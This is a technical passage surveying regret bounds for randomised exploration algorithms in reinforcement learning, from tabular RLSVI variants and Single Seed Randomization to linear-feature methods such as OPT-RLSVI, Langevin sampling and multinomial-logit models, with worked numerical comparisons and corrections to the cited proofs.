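Such a value does harm even in states that the agent rarely reaches. Suppose an action leads to a rare state with probability 1%, but did so 2% of the time in the data. This error in the model shifts the action's estimated value by 0.1 if the state's estimated value is wrong by 10, but by 3.6 if it is wrong by 360. A shift of 3.6 is more than a third of the most the agent could earn in the episode. Posterior sampling avoids this problem because each sample is a genuine environment with rewards between 0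 and 1.

The obvious remedy is to cap the noisy values at $H-h+1$, the most an agent can still earn from step $h$. With independent noise, this breaks the optimism lemma. Consider a chain of $H$ steps with one action at each step and a reward of 1 every time, and suppose the agent's model is exactly right. The true value at step $h$ is $H-h+1$, so a capped estimate can match it but never exceed it. Let $d_h$ be the shortfall of the estimate at step $h$. The capped recursion is

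$$d_h=\max(0,\;d_{h+1}-w_h).$$

Without the cap, the estimate at the start is optimistic whenever the total noise is positive, which is half the time. With the cap, the shortfall at the start is zero only if $w_1$, $w_1+w_2$ and every longer sum up to $w_1+\dots+w_H$ are non-negative. By a classical result on random walks, this has probability $\binom{2H}{H}/4^H$ for independent Gaussian noise of equal size at each step. The probability is 0.18 for 10 steps and 0.11 for 25, and it falls like $1/\sqrt{\pi H}$. It is lower than without the cap because the cap discards large positive noise that would have offset negative noise at earlier steps. Any error in the model lowers it further. Since the regret bound contains $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of optimism, the cap loses a factor of at least $\sqrt H$ from the reduction in regret it was meant to provide.

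Xiong and colleagues give another reason to avoid this cap. If the true value of a state is close to $H-h+1$, noise of any size pushes the estimate over the cap with constant probability, so capping never stops and its effect on regret cannot be bounded as if it were limited to early episodes.

### C-RLSVI: the maximum value for rarely tried actions

Agrawal and colleagues let the visit count decide when to clip. C-RLSVI, their clipped version of RLSVI, uses the same Gaussian noise as Russo's theorem, but it sets the estimate of any step, state and action with at most

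$$\alpha_k=4H^3S\,\ln(2HSAk)\,\ln(40SAT/\delta)$$

visits to the maximum, $H-h+1$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. The threshold is high enough that, once a count passes it, the noise and the model error together come to less than 1.

Clipping keeps all the values in range. Suppose the estimates at step $h+1$ differ from $Q^*$ by at most $H-h$. An unclipped estimate at step $h$ carries over that difference and adds less than 1 to it. A clipped estimate equals $H-h+1$, and $Q^*$ lies between 0 and $H-h+1$. In both cases the difference at step $h$ is at most $H-h+1$. The factor $H^{5/2}\sqrt S$ in the transition error therefore becomes $H$.

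The printed pseudocode clips the table only after the backward recursion, but this induction requires clipped values inside the recursion, so an implementation should clip at every step.

With clipping inside the recursion, the optimism lemma of Agrawal and colleagues also holds for episodes in which the agent meets a clipped action. They leave these episodes out of the lemma and warn that clipping weakens the optimism that the noise provides. The extended proof follows the optimal policy through the estimated model, as in the original, but stops at the first clipped action. The estimate there is the maximum, so its gap to $Q^*$ is at least zero. The remaining terms form a Gaussian sum over the earlier unclipped actions, and the same Cauchy–Schwarz step applies to it. Because clipping depends only on visit counts, the noise on these actions still has mean zero given the history. This would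 not hold if clipping depended on the noisy value itself. The probability of optimism stays at least $\Phi(-\sqrt2)\approx0.079$.

For the pessimism term, the proof uses the conditioning inequality with a lower value $V_{\text{low}}$, as Zanette and colleagues do. Unrolling the two resulting gaps along the agent's path gives sums of order

- $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ for the error of the empirical model on $V^*$,
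- $H\sqrt T$ for the randomness of the next states,
- $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$ for the transition error times the gap between the noisy value and $V^*$,
- $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ for the noise.

The noise now dominates the regret, which is of order $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ with probability $1-\delta$. Russo bounded only the expected regret, a bound that allows occasional very bad runs.

Clipping also adds regret that does not grow with $T$, except through logarithms. Each episode in which the agent meets a clipped action can add $H$ to the regret, and there are at most $HSA\cdot\alpha_k$ such episodes. The product is of order $H^5S^2A$, although the paper gives $H^4S^2A$. The theorem treats it as a lower-order term, but it is large for realistic run lengths. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and $\delta=0.1$, the threshold $\alpha_k$ is about 20 million visits. No count can reach it in a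 million episodes, so every estimate stays at its maximum for the entire run and the agent chooses between tied actions. A practical version needs a much smaller threshold than the one in the proof.

The regret bound still exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $H\sqrt S$. Agrawal and colleagues attribute $\sqrt{HS}$ of this to the size of the noise, and suggest that a variance-based analysis could remove the other $\sqrt H$. They also note that reducing the noise alone would not be enough, because the transition term in the list still contains a full factor of $S$.

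### One random number per episode

Single Seed Randomization (SSR), the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, removes $\sqrt{HS}$ from the noise by drawing one standard normal number $z_k$ per episode and using it everywhere:

$$Q_{k,h}(s,a)=\hat R_h(s,a)+\hat P_hV_{k,h+1}(s,a)+\sigma_k(h,s,a)\,z_k.$$

The simpler of its two noise sizes is, up to a small correction, the Hoeffding bonus:

$$\sigma_k(h,s,a)=H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2HSAk^2)}{n+1}}+\frac{H}{n+1}.$$

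In effect, SSR is UCBVI with a bonus whose size and sign the agent redraws before each episode. The bonus is at least as large as the error everywhere when $z_k$ is 1 or more, but a negative $z_k$ lowers each action's estimated value in proportion to the uncertainty about that action.

Sharing one noise draw across all steps makes an optimistic estimate much more likely when the horizon is long. Suppose $H=25$ and the optimal policy passes through one state per step, where the model underestimates by the same amount $b$ each time. The total error is $25b$. If each step has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $b$, the total noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{25}\,b=5b$. The estimate is then optimistic with probability $\Phi(-5)$, about 3 in 10 million, and the mean wait for an optimistic episode is about 3.5 million episodes. If all the steps share one standard normal draw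 $z_k$, the total noise is $25b\,z_k$, which is at least as large as the error whenever $z_k\ge1$. This happens with probability $\Phi(-1)$, or 0.159, so the mean wait is about 6 episodes.

Independent noise can reach the same probability if its standard deviation is $5b$ at every step. But the regret bound adds up the noise sizes along the path, which gives $125b$ instead of the shared draw's $25b$, a ratio of $\sqrt H$. When the optimal policy also spreads over many states, independent draws cancel across states as well, and the ratio grows by a further factor of up to $\sqrt S$.

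RLSVI's guarantee covers only the estimate at the starting state. Under SSR, because the draw is shared, $z_k\ge1$ makes the estimates optimistic at every state and step at once, by the same induction as in the UCBVI proof. Similarly, $z_k\le-1$ makes them all pessimistic. Xiong and colleagues prove that each event has probability at least $\Phi(1.9)-\Phi(1)\approx0.13$. This is slightly below the normal tail probability of 0.159 because the proof sets aside extreme draws.

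SSR needs visit counts to set $\sigma_k(h,s,a)$ for its shared draw, whereas RLSVI can add noise to recorded rewards without them. For larger problems, Xiong and colleagues suggest adding a random regularisation term to the value regression and tuning the noise size by hand.

### Clipping at twice the range

SSR still needs a limit on its values, so it keeps every state value between $-2(H-h+1)$ and $2(H-h+1)$. Neither earlier rule suits its proof, which needs pessimism as well as optimism. C-RLSVI's rule fixes the estimate of a rarely tried action at the maximum, where it can never be pessimistic. A cap at $H-h+1$ would never stop altering the estimates in states with high values.

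The factor of 2 makes clipping rare. The limit grows by 2 with each step back from the end of the episode, whereas a reward adds at most 1. An estimate can therefore cross the limit only if the noise at some step exceeds 1 in absolute value, which requires a small visit count. The proof shows that no clipping occurs at any state on the agent's path whose visit count is at least of order $H^2$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with a threshold of order $H^3S$ for C-RLSVI.

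Clipping preserves optimism because the true value lies within the limits. If the estimate before clipping is at least $V^*_h(s)$, so is the smaller of that estimate and $2(H-h+1)$. Clipping also preserves pessimism, by the same reasoning with the signs reversed.

### Errors without a sign

The sum for C-RLSVI showed that the transition error has to improve along with the noise. In SSR the second factor of the product $(\hat P_h-P_h)(V_{k,h+1}-V^*_{h+1})$ can have either sign, so the one-sided bound from the UCBVI proof fails, and Xiong and colleagues work with the absolute value. Let $V^{+}$ and $V^{-}$ be the values of $\pi_k$ when the noise sits at its largest plausible positive or negative level. Constant-probability optimism limits how far $V^*$ can lie above the agent's estimates, and constant-probability pessimism limits how far it can lie below. Together they give

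$$|V^*_h-V_{k,h}|\;\le\;C_1\Big(|V^{+}_h-V^{\pi_k}_h|+|V^{-}_h-V^{\pi_k}_h|\Big)$$

at the states the agent visits, where $C_1$ is one over the smaller of the proven probabilities. The right side again contains only errors in valuing the policy that the agent plays. The Bernstein step from the UCBVI proof then turns the product into a small multiple of the next step's errors plus a term of order $SH^2/n$, and the recursion closes without the extra $\sqrt S$.

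With Hoeffding noise the regret is of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}+H^4S^2A$ with high probability. This matches UCBVI with the Hoeffding bonus in its leading term.

The small multiple in the recursion is proportional to $C_1/H$, and compounding it over $H$ steps adds a factor of $e^{3C_1}$ to the bound's leading constant. With $C_1$ about 10.9, this factor is about $1.5\times10^{14}$. In the running example, the bound is smaller than the trivial bound $T$ only after more than $10^{31}$ steps. The large constant looks like an artifact of the proof, because the Bernstein step allows a smaller multiple of the next error in exchange for a proportionally larger $1/n$ term. Making the multiple about 33 times smaller should reduce the compounded factor to about $e$, while making the lower-order term about 33 times larger.

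### Noise that follows the variance

Xiong and colleagues remove the last $\sqrt H$ as Azar and colleagues did for the bonus, by scaling the noise with the empirical variance of the next value. With $L=\ln(2HSAk^2)$, the noise size is

$$\sigma_k=\sqrt{\frac{16\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V_{k,h+1})\,L}{n+1}}+\frac{65HL}{n+1}+\sqrt{\frac{L}{n+1}}.$$

Raising the value of a poor next state can bring the next values closer together, which lowers their variance and so lowers the noise term. This can break the induction for optimism, which requires a higher value at step $h+1$ to give a higher estimate at step $h$. The term $65HL/(n+1)$ and a limit on $z_k$ fix this, because the gain in the mean outweighs the loss in the noise when $|z_k|\le1.5$ and the count is at least 3. The proof therefore counts only draws between 1 and 1.5 as optimistic, and the guaranteed probability falls to $\Phi(1.5)-\Phi(1)\approx0.092$.

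Let $U$ be the sum of the variance-based noise sizes along the agent's path. By Cauchy–Schwarz it is at most the square root of $HSA$ times the total variance. The variances of the true next values add up to at most $H^2$ per episode, or $HT$ over the run. The variance in the formula, however, belongs to the agent's noisy estimate, which differs from the truth by errors that $U$ itself controls. This gives an inequality with $U$ on both sides,

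$$U\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{HSA\,(HT+H^2U)},$$

and solving it gives $U$ of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ once $T$ is large. The regret of SSR with this noise is of order $H\sqrt{SAT}+H^4S^2A$, so the leading term matches the lower bound up to logarithms. Before this result, only optimistic algorithms had matched it.

With these constants, the term $65HL/(n+1)$ keeps the variance-based noise larger than the Hoeffding noise for many visits. In the running example at episode one million, this lasts until about 570,000 visits if the next value has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is above about 2.25, the variance-based noise is always larger.

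### Results from 2026

Two recent papers reach the same leading rate for algorithms close to these, and both have to do without guaranteed optimism.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that plain posterior sampling has Bayesian regret of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for every prior, including priors that link different states and steps. This improves on the general bound from 2013 by a factor of $\sqrt S$. Their obstacle is again a transition model that depends on the value function it multiplies, here because the agent sampled both together. They insert the empirical transitions between the sampled and the true ones. This leaves the sampled model's error on its own optimal value, the true model's error on its own optimal value, and a remainder

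$$(\hat P_h-P_h)(V^*_{\text{sampled}}-V^*_{\text{true}}).$$

Only the remainder has an extra factor of $\sqrt S$, and a variance argument keeps that factor out of the leading term. The algorithm needs neither clipping nor enlarged noise. But like the earlier Bayesian bounds, the result gives no guarantee for a fixed environment.

The other paper, *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026), removes the logarithmic factors that the rates above leave out. According to the paper, the expected regret of SSR contains an extra factor of $(\ln K)^{3/2}$ and that of UCBVI a factor of $\ln K$. At $K = 10^6$ episodes, these are about 51 and 14. UCBVI has this factor because it applies a bonus with a fixed logarithm on every visit, to make sure that its estimates are never too low. The paper's algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, lets the logarithm shrink as visits accumulate. Its estimates can then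 fall below the truth, and the proof bounds the shortfall using an inequality under which large shortfalls are much less likely than small ones. The expected regret is of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, with no logarithmic factor, once $K$ is large enough.

MORE-UCBVI adds no noise, so it is not a randomised method, but it gives up guaranteed optimism for a similar reason, since the guarantee would take a larger bonus than the regret bound needs. Its constants are also large. One part of its bonus is $4096H^2S\ln(10HS^2AK^4)/n$, which in the running example stays above the maximum value until an action has about 27 million visits. Zamir and colleagues list SSR among the algorithms that are optimistic with high probability, but SSR's own lemmas guarantee optimism only with the constant probabilities given above.

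### The tabular rates

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with $T$. The last column gives each rate divided by the lower bound $H\sqrt{SAT}$ for 10 states and 10 steps. All the guarantees are worst-case except the one for posterior sampling.

| Algorithm | Noise or bonus after $n$ visits | Clipping rule | Regret | Multiple of lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSVI, as the theorem states | Independent draws, $H^{3/2}\sqrt{S/n}$ | None | $H^{5/2}S^{3/2}\sqrt{AT}$ | 316 |
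| RLSVI, from the printed lemmas | Same | None | $H^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{AT}$ | 1,000 |
| C-RLSVI | Same | Set to $H-h+1$ up to $\alpha_k$ visits | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | 32 |
| SSR, Hoeffding noise | One shared draw, $H/\sqrt n$ | Keep within $\pm2(H-h+1)$ | $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$ | 3.2 |
| SSR, variance-based noise | One shared draw, standard deviation of next value over $\sqrt n$ | Keep within $\pm2(H-h+1)$ | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 1 |
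| Posterior sampling (Bayesian regret) | One sampled environment | None needed | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 1 |
| UCBVI, variance-based bonus | Fixed bonus, standard deviation of next value over $\sqrt n$ | Cap at $H$ | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 1 |
| MORE-UCBVI | Same, with a shrinking logarithm | Cap at $H-h+1$ | $H\sqrt{SAT}$, no logarithms | 1 |

The four algorithms at the lower bound differ in how long a run must be before the leading term dominates. SSR with variance-based noise needs $T$ of order $H^6S^3A$, or about 200 million episodes in the running example, before counting logarithmic factors. UCBVI's original condition, $T\ge H^3S^3A$, becomes the same requirement if one counts each state separately at every step. The corresponding figure for posterior sampling is $S^3AH$ episodes, or 20,000.

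## Extending the proof to linear features

All the tabular bounds grow with the number of states, because the agent has to gather data on each state separately. If a state is a list of continuous measurements, the agent may never see the same one twice. Every count then stays at 0 or 1, and the noise never shrinks. The agent then has to learn about one state from its experience of others, which it can do if states and actions share features.

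### Linear Markov decision processes

Suppose that each state and action has a known vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features. A Markov decision process is linear, or low-rank, if each step $h$ has an unknown vector $\theta^r_h$ and an unknown function $\psi_h$, which assigns $d$ numbers to every possible next state, such that

$$R_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^r_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi_h(s').$$

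One can build such an environment from $d$ basic behaviours, each with its own mean reward and next-state probabilities. The features of a state-action pair give the proportions in which it mixes these behaviours. The tabular setting is the special case $d=SA$, where each state-action pair has its own behaviour.

The definition makes the value function of every policy linear in the features. Putting it into the Bellman equation gives

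$$Q^\pi_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\theta^r_h+\int\psi_h(s')\,V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\,ds'\Big),$$

and the bracket is a vector of $d$ numbers that does not depend on $s$ or $a$. The agent therefore has to estimate only $d$ numbers per step. It does not learn the transition probabilities themselves, and with infinitely many states it could not, because $\psi_h$ may take unrelated values at different next states.

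### From counts to a matrix

Least-squares value iteration estimates these vectors by regression, working back from the last step. With $V_{h+1}$ the value estimate for the next step, and the sum running over the records of earlier episodes,

$$\hat\theta_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i\big(r_i+V_{h+1}(s'_i)\big),\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ replaces the visit counts. The uncertainty about an action with features $\phi$ is proportional to $u_h(\phi)=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$. In the tabular case, $\Lambda_h$ is diagonal with entries $n+1$, so $u_h=1/\sqrt{n+1}$ and the formulas reduce to the tabular ones.

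Suppose $d=2$, and the agent has tried an action with features $(1,0)$ eight times and one with features $(0,1)$ three times. Then $\Lambda_h$ has 9 and 4 on its diagonal. A third action with features $(0.5,0.5)$ has $u_h^2=0.25/9+0.25/4\approx0.09$, so it has about 11 effective visits, although the agent has never tried it. That is more than either of the other two actions has, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of their error.

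### The algorithm and its one-step error

OPT-RLSVI, the algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, runs this regression before each episode and perturbs the result at every step:

$$\bar\theta_h=\hat\theta_h+\xi_h,\qquad \xi_h\sim N(0,\sigma^2\Lambda_h^{-1}).$$

The estimate for features $\phi$ is $\phi^\top\bar\theta_h$, and its noise has standard deviation $\sigma u_h(\phi)$, which is largest in the directions the agent has explored least. All states at a given step share the same noise vector, so actions with similar features receive similar noise. The agent then acts greedily, apart from a rule for poorly explored directions, described below.

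To see how far the estimate can be off, take the next value in each record, $V_{h+1}(s'_i)$, and split it into its expected value under the true transitions and a random deviation $e_i$. The mean reward plus the expected next value is exactly linear in $\phi_i$, so the regression recovers that part, apart from a small effect of the identity matrix in $\Lambda_h$. What remains is

$$\eta_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_i\phi_i e_i,$$

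which Zanette and colleagues call the environment noise. For any policy $\pi$ it follows that

$$\phi^\top\bar\theta_h-Q^\pi_h(s,a)=\phi^\top\eta_h+\phi^\top\xi_h+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V_{h+1}(s')-V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

The expectation is over the true environment, whereas Russo's optimism proof follows the optimal policy through the estimated model, so that every model error multiplies the fixed function $V^*$. That approach needs the estimated model's transition weights to be probabilities, but the weights implied by regression on features can be negative and need not add up to one.

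Going through the true environment has a price. The deviations $e_i$ involve $V_{h+1}$, which depends on the data, so the obstacle from the tabular proofs returns. Zanette and colleagues follow Jin and colleagues and bound the error for every value function the algorithm could possibly produce. The $d$ entries of $\bar\theta$ and the $d^2$ entries of $\Lambda^{-1}$ determine such a function. A fine grid over $d+d^2$ numbers has a number of points whose logarithm is of order $d^2$, and this logarithm enters the bound under a square root. With high probability, for every $\phi$,

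$$|\phi^\top\eta_h|\le m\,u_h(\phi),\qquad m\text{ of order }dH.$$

For a single fixed function, $m$ would be of order $H\sqrt d$.

### Optimism as a random walk

As in the tabular proof, the agent's estimate at the start is at least its estimate for $\pi^*$. Applying the one-step formula along the path of $\pi^*$ gives, as long as every estimate on the way is linear in the features,

$$V_1(s_1)-V^*_1(s_1)\;\ge\;\sum_{h=1}^H\phi_h^{*\top}(\xi_h+\eta_h),$$

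where $\phi^*_h$ is the average feature vector that $\pi^*$ meets at step $h$ in the true environment. These averages do not depend on the noise the agent draws.

The sum is a one-dimensional random walk. At step $h$ the injected noise moves it up or down by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma u_h(\phi^*_h)$, and the environment noise can push it down by at most $m\,u_h(\phi^*_h)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total downward push is at most

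$$m\sum_h u_h(\phi^*_h)\;\le\;\sqrt H\,m\Big(\sum_h u_h(\phi^*_h)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The total noise has standard deviation $\sigma\big(\sum_h u_h(\phi^*_h)^2\big)^{1/2}$. Setting $\sigma=\sqrt H\,m$ makes this equal to the bound on the walk's total downward drift, so the walk ends at or above zero with probability at least $\Phi(-1)\approx0.159$.

The tabular proof needed an inflation of $\sqrt{HS}$ because it applied Cauchy–Schwarz to a sum over every pair of step and state. With linear features, the noise at each step is a single vector, and averaging its effect over states gives its inner product with the average feature vector, so the sum has only $H$ terms. But the noise isn't smaller overall, since $m$ is already of order $dH$. In a table with $d=SA$, OPT-RLSVI's noise after $n$ visits is of order $H^{3/2}SA/\sqrt n$, compared with $H^{3/2}\sqrt{S/n}$ for tabular RLSVI.

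Zanette and colleagues' full lemma gives the probability of optimism as $\Phi(-1)/2$, or 0.079, to allow for extreme noise draws that violate the limits the proof assumes. This allowance is generous, because once the data satisfy the bound on $\eta_h$, such draws have probability at most $\delta/(16K)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. The chance of optimism is then practically $\Phi(-1)$. The lemma is also stated for every history but, like Russo's, it holds only when the data are accurate enough.

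### Clipping and default values

An agent cannot simply leave its linear estimates uncapped, because regression extrapolates. Suppose the agent has data only for actions with features $(0.6,0.4)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. Since $(1,0)=5\,(0.6,0.4)-4\,(0.5,0.5)$, the regression estimate for an action with features $(1,0)$ is five times the estimate for the first action minus four times the estimate for the second. If the first estimate is too high by 1 and the second too low by 1, the result is too high by 9. The agent then uses this result as a target for the previous step, where regression can magnify the error again. Tabular estimates do not magnify errors this way, because each one is an average of its targets.

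LSVI-UCB, the optimistic algorithm of Jin and colleagues, caps every estimate at $H$. In OPT-RLSVI, a cap would make optimism less likely, as in the capped chain earlier. It would also stop the estimate from being linear at states where the noise was high, so the averages $\phi^*_h$ would depend on the noise and the walk would no longer be Gaussian.

Zanette and colleagues instead choose the estimate based only on how well the agent has explored a direction. If $u_h(\phi)$ is above a threshold $\alpha_U$, the estimate is a default value of $H-h+1$, the maximum. If $u_h(\phi)$ is below $\alpha_L=\alpha_U/2$, the estimate is the noisy linear one. In between, the algorithm interpolates between the two, which keeps the value function continuous, as the grid argument requires. The paper's main text swaps the interpolation weights, so an implementation should follow the appendix, where the weight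 on the default rises from 0 at $\alpha_L$ to 1 at $\alpha_U$.

The threshold is low enough that, below it, the noise and the regression error sum to at most one half. Every estimate then stays within $H-h+1$ of $Q^*_h$ by the induction used for C-RLSVI, so ordinary clipping is unnecessary. The rule also preserves the walk, as C-RLSVI's clipping does, because it does not depend on the current noise and a default value is never below the true value. OPT-RLSVI came before C-RLSVI. Zanette and colleagues suggested that default values could improve the horizon dependence of tabular RLSVI, and C-RLSVI later achieved such an improvement.

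The default values cost regret only while the agent is exploring. Each visit to a poorly explored direction adds to $\Lambda_h$ and lowers the uncertainty there. A standard result for linear bandits, which replaces the pigeonhole principle of the tabular proofs, limits the total:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\min\{1,u_h(\phi_{h,k})^2\}\;\le\;2d\ln(1+K),$$

where $\phi_{h,k}$ is the feature vector the agent meets at step $h$ of episode $k$, assumed to have length at most one. Visits with $u_h>\alpha_L$ can therefore number at most about $d/\alpha_L^2$ at each step. The threshold is of order $(dH)^{-3/2}$, so with $H$ steps and a loss of up to $H$ each time, the total is of order

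$$H^2\cdot d\cdot(dH)^3=H^5d^4.$$

This grows with $T$ only through logarithms, but it is large. With 20 features and 10 steps, a direction needs on the order of 8 million effective visits, ignoring constants, to leave the default region.

### The rate, and where the extra factor comes from

The conditioning inequality turns the pessimism term into errors along the agent's own path, and the limit on total uncertainty bounds their sum. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the values of $u_h$ along the path add up to at most order $\sqrt{dHT}$. Multiplying this by the largest error per unit of $u_h$ gives the regret bound.

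For LSVI-UCB that factor is the bonus multiplier, of order $dH$, which gives $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$. For OPT-RLSVI it is the largest plausible noise, of order $(dH)^{3/2}$, and the regret is of order

$$H^2d^2\sqrt T+H^5d^4$$

with high probability. The leading term is $\sqrt{dH}$ times that of LSVI-UCB, about 14 times with 20 features and 10 steps.

The $\sqrt H$ comes from setting $\sigma=\sqrt H\,m$, which makes up for the cancellation between independent draws at different steps. The $\sqrt d$ comes from the agent's choice of actions. The noise in a direction fixed beforehand is typically about $\sigma u_h$. But the agent picks the action that looks best after the noise is added, so the proof allows for the worst direction, in which a Gaussian vector with $d$ entries reaches about $\sqrt d\,\sigma u_h$, or 4.5 times as much with 20 features. Zanette and colleagues expected the extra factor,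 since the problem has $dH$ unknown parameters in total, but whether sampling methods can avoid it is an open question even in one-step bandits.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $d=20$ and $H=10$, the bound for LSVI-UCB drops below the trivial bound $T$ after 8 million steps, while the bound for OPT-RLSVI takes about 22 billion. The OPT-RLSVI bound is also loose in the tabular case. With $d=SA$, its leading term is $H^2S^2A^2\sqrt T$, which for 10 states and 2 actions is 28 times the rate of C-RLSVI.

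### When the features do not fit

Suppose the reward and the transition probabilities are only within $\zeta$ of linear. The value functions are then no longer exactly linear, and each regression target can be off by up to about $\zeta H$ in a way that does not average out. Zanette and colleagues bound the resulting error in the estimate by

$$4\zeta H\big(\sqrt{dk}\,u_h(\phi)+1\big)$$

in episode $k$. In a typical direction $u_h$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/k}$, so the error settles at about $4\zeta dH$ however much data the agent collects. An error that stays constant at every step adds up to regret proportional to $T$.

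Jin and colleagues prove that LSVI-UCB's regret grows by a term of order $\zeta dHT$, provided that the bonus also grows to cover the misfit, which means that the designer needs to know $\zeta$. For OPT-RLSVI the printed extra term is $\zeta dH(1+\zeta dH^2)T$. This is too small by the paper's own definitions. The misfit enlarges $m$, and the largest plausible noise is $\sqrt{dH}$ times $m$, but the last step of the calculation leaves that factor out. Restoring it gives

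$$\zeta(dH)^{3/2}T+\zeta^2d^3H^4T.$$

With a misfit of $\zeta=0.001$, 20 features and 10 steps, and ignoring constants, LSVI-UCB's misfit term is $0.2T$. OPT-RLSVI's printed term is $0.6T$, but its corrected term is over $80T$, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed $T$. The corrected bound is informative only if the misfit is about 0.0001 or less.

The linear assumption is hard to weaken while keeping the method. Jin and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, Bellman updates keep every linear value function linear under every policy only if the transitions themselves are linear.

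### Langevin sampling

OPT-RLSVI draws from a Gaussian whose covariance it has to compute, which is possible only for linear estimates. Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, replace the draw with noisy gradient descent. Their algorithm, LMC-LSVI, starts from the previous episode's weights $w$ and repeats the update

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\nabla L(w)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,I),$$

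where $L$ is the regression loss, $\eta$ a step size and $\beta$ a constant that sets the noise level. The method is called Langevin Monte Carlo. After many updates, $w$ is distributed roughly in proportion to $e^{-\beta L(w)}$. For a linear fit the loss is quadratic, so this is a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta_h$ with covariance $\Lambda_h^{-1}/(2\beta)$, the same shape as the noise in OPT-RLSVI. The agent needs only gradients, so the same procedure works for a neural network.

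The number of updates depends on how unevenly the agent has explored. With $d=20$, $H=10$ and a million episodes, the theorem requires about 4,100 updates at each step of each episode if the best-explored direction has 100 times as much data as the worst.

LMC-LSVI has regret of order $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$, which matches LSVI-UCB. Its noise scale is of order $H\sqrt d$, smaller than in OPT-RLSVI. A factor of $\sqrt d$ of this reduction comes from having fewer parameters. LMC-LSVI uses ordinary capping instead of default values, so only the $d$ weights determine its value functions, and the grid argument contributes a factor of $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$.

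The guarantee holds only for failure probabilities above $1/(2\sqrt{2e\pi})\approx0.12$. Ishfaq and colleagues attribute this to the estimate being optimistic only with constant probability. The conditioning inequality would normally remove such a floor, since it turns constant-probability optimism in each episode into a bound for the whole run. The missing $\sqrt H$ is also a worry, because without it the random-walk argument guarantees optimism at the start only with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt H)$, and capping lowers this further. Ishfaq and colleagues also analyse a version that takes the highest of several samples. Its failure probability can be made as small as one likes, and it supports the rate much more firmly than the single draw does.

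*More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (2024) lowers the rate by another factor of $\sqrt d$. It samples from a distribution that gives extra weight to value functions with a high value at the starting state. The extra weight provides the optimism, so the proof does not need the estimate to be optimistic with constant probability. The expected regret in linear problems is of order $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$ plus a term for the sampler's error, so the rate holds only if the sampler comes close enough to its target distribution.

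The table compares the leading terms with the lower bound $dH\sqrt T$, again for 20 features and 10 steps.

| Algorithm | Leading regret | Multiple of lower bound | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 14 | In every episode, with high probability |
| OPT-RLSVI | $d^2H^2\sqrt T$ | 200 | Probability $\Phi(-1)$ at the start |
| LMC-LSVI, one draw | $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | 14 | Constant probability; failure probability must exceed 0.12 |
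| Approximate sampling with a tilt | $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$, plus sampling error | 3.2 | Built into the sampling distribution |

### Multinomial-logit transitions

Linear transitions are a demanding assumption, because $\phi^\top\psi_h(s')$ has to be non-negative and sum to one for every state and action. A multinomial-logit model satisfies both conditions automatically. It gives each possible next state a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

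$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\exp\big(\phi(s,a,s')^\top\theta_h\big)}{\sum_{\tilde s}\exp\big(\phi(s,a,\tilde s)^\top\theta_h\big)}.$$

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave the first randomised algorithms for this model in *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation*, assuming that the agent knows the rewards. One of them, RRL-MNL, again relies on being optimistic often rather than always, and it draws several noise vectors and uses the most favourable to make optimism frequent enough. Its regret is of order $\kappa^{-1}d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$. Its computation per episode does not grow over the run, whereas OPT-RLSVI and LSVI-UCB go back over all earlier records before each episode.

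The constant $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the product of the probabilities of any two reachable next states. If 100 next states are reachable, $\kappa^{-1}$ is at least 10,000. As *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logit Function Approximation* (2024) points out, a bound that grows with the number of reachable states defeats the purpose of using features. A second algorithm by Cho and colleagues, ORRL-MNL, measures uncertainty with the local slope of the logit model and has regret of order

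$$d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T+\kappa^{-1}d^2H^2,$$

so $\kappa$ no longer multiplies the part that grows with $T$. Their bonus-based version of the same algorithm has a leading term of $dH^{3/2}\sqrt T$. The randomised one is again worse by $\sqrt d$, but not by the $\sqrt H$ that OPT-RLSVI also pays. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) has since tightened the benchmark for this model with bounds that improve when the next value varies little.

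## When the extra noise is needed and when it is not

The regret bound for OPT-RLSVI is larger than the one for LSVI-UCB by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$. The $\sqrt d$ part appears even when an episode has only one step, which makes the problem a linear bandit. Most of what researchers know about avoiding the $\sqrt d$ comes from linear bandits.

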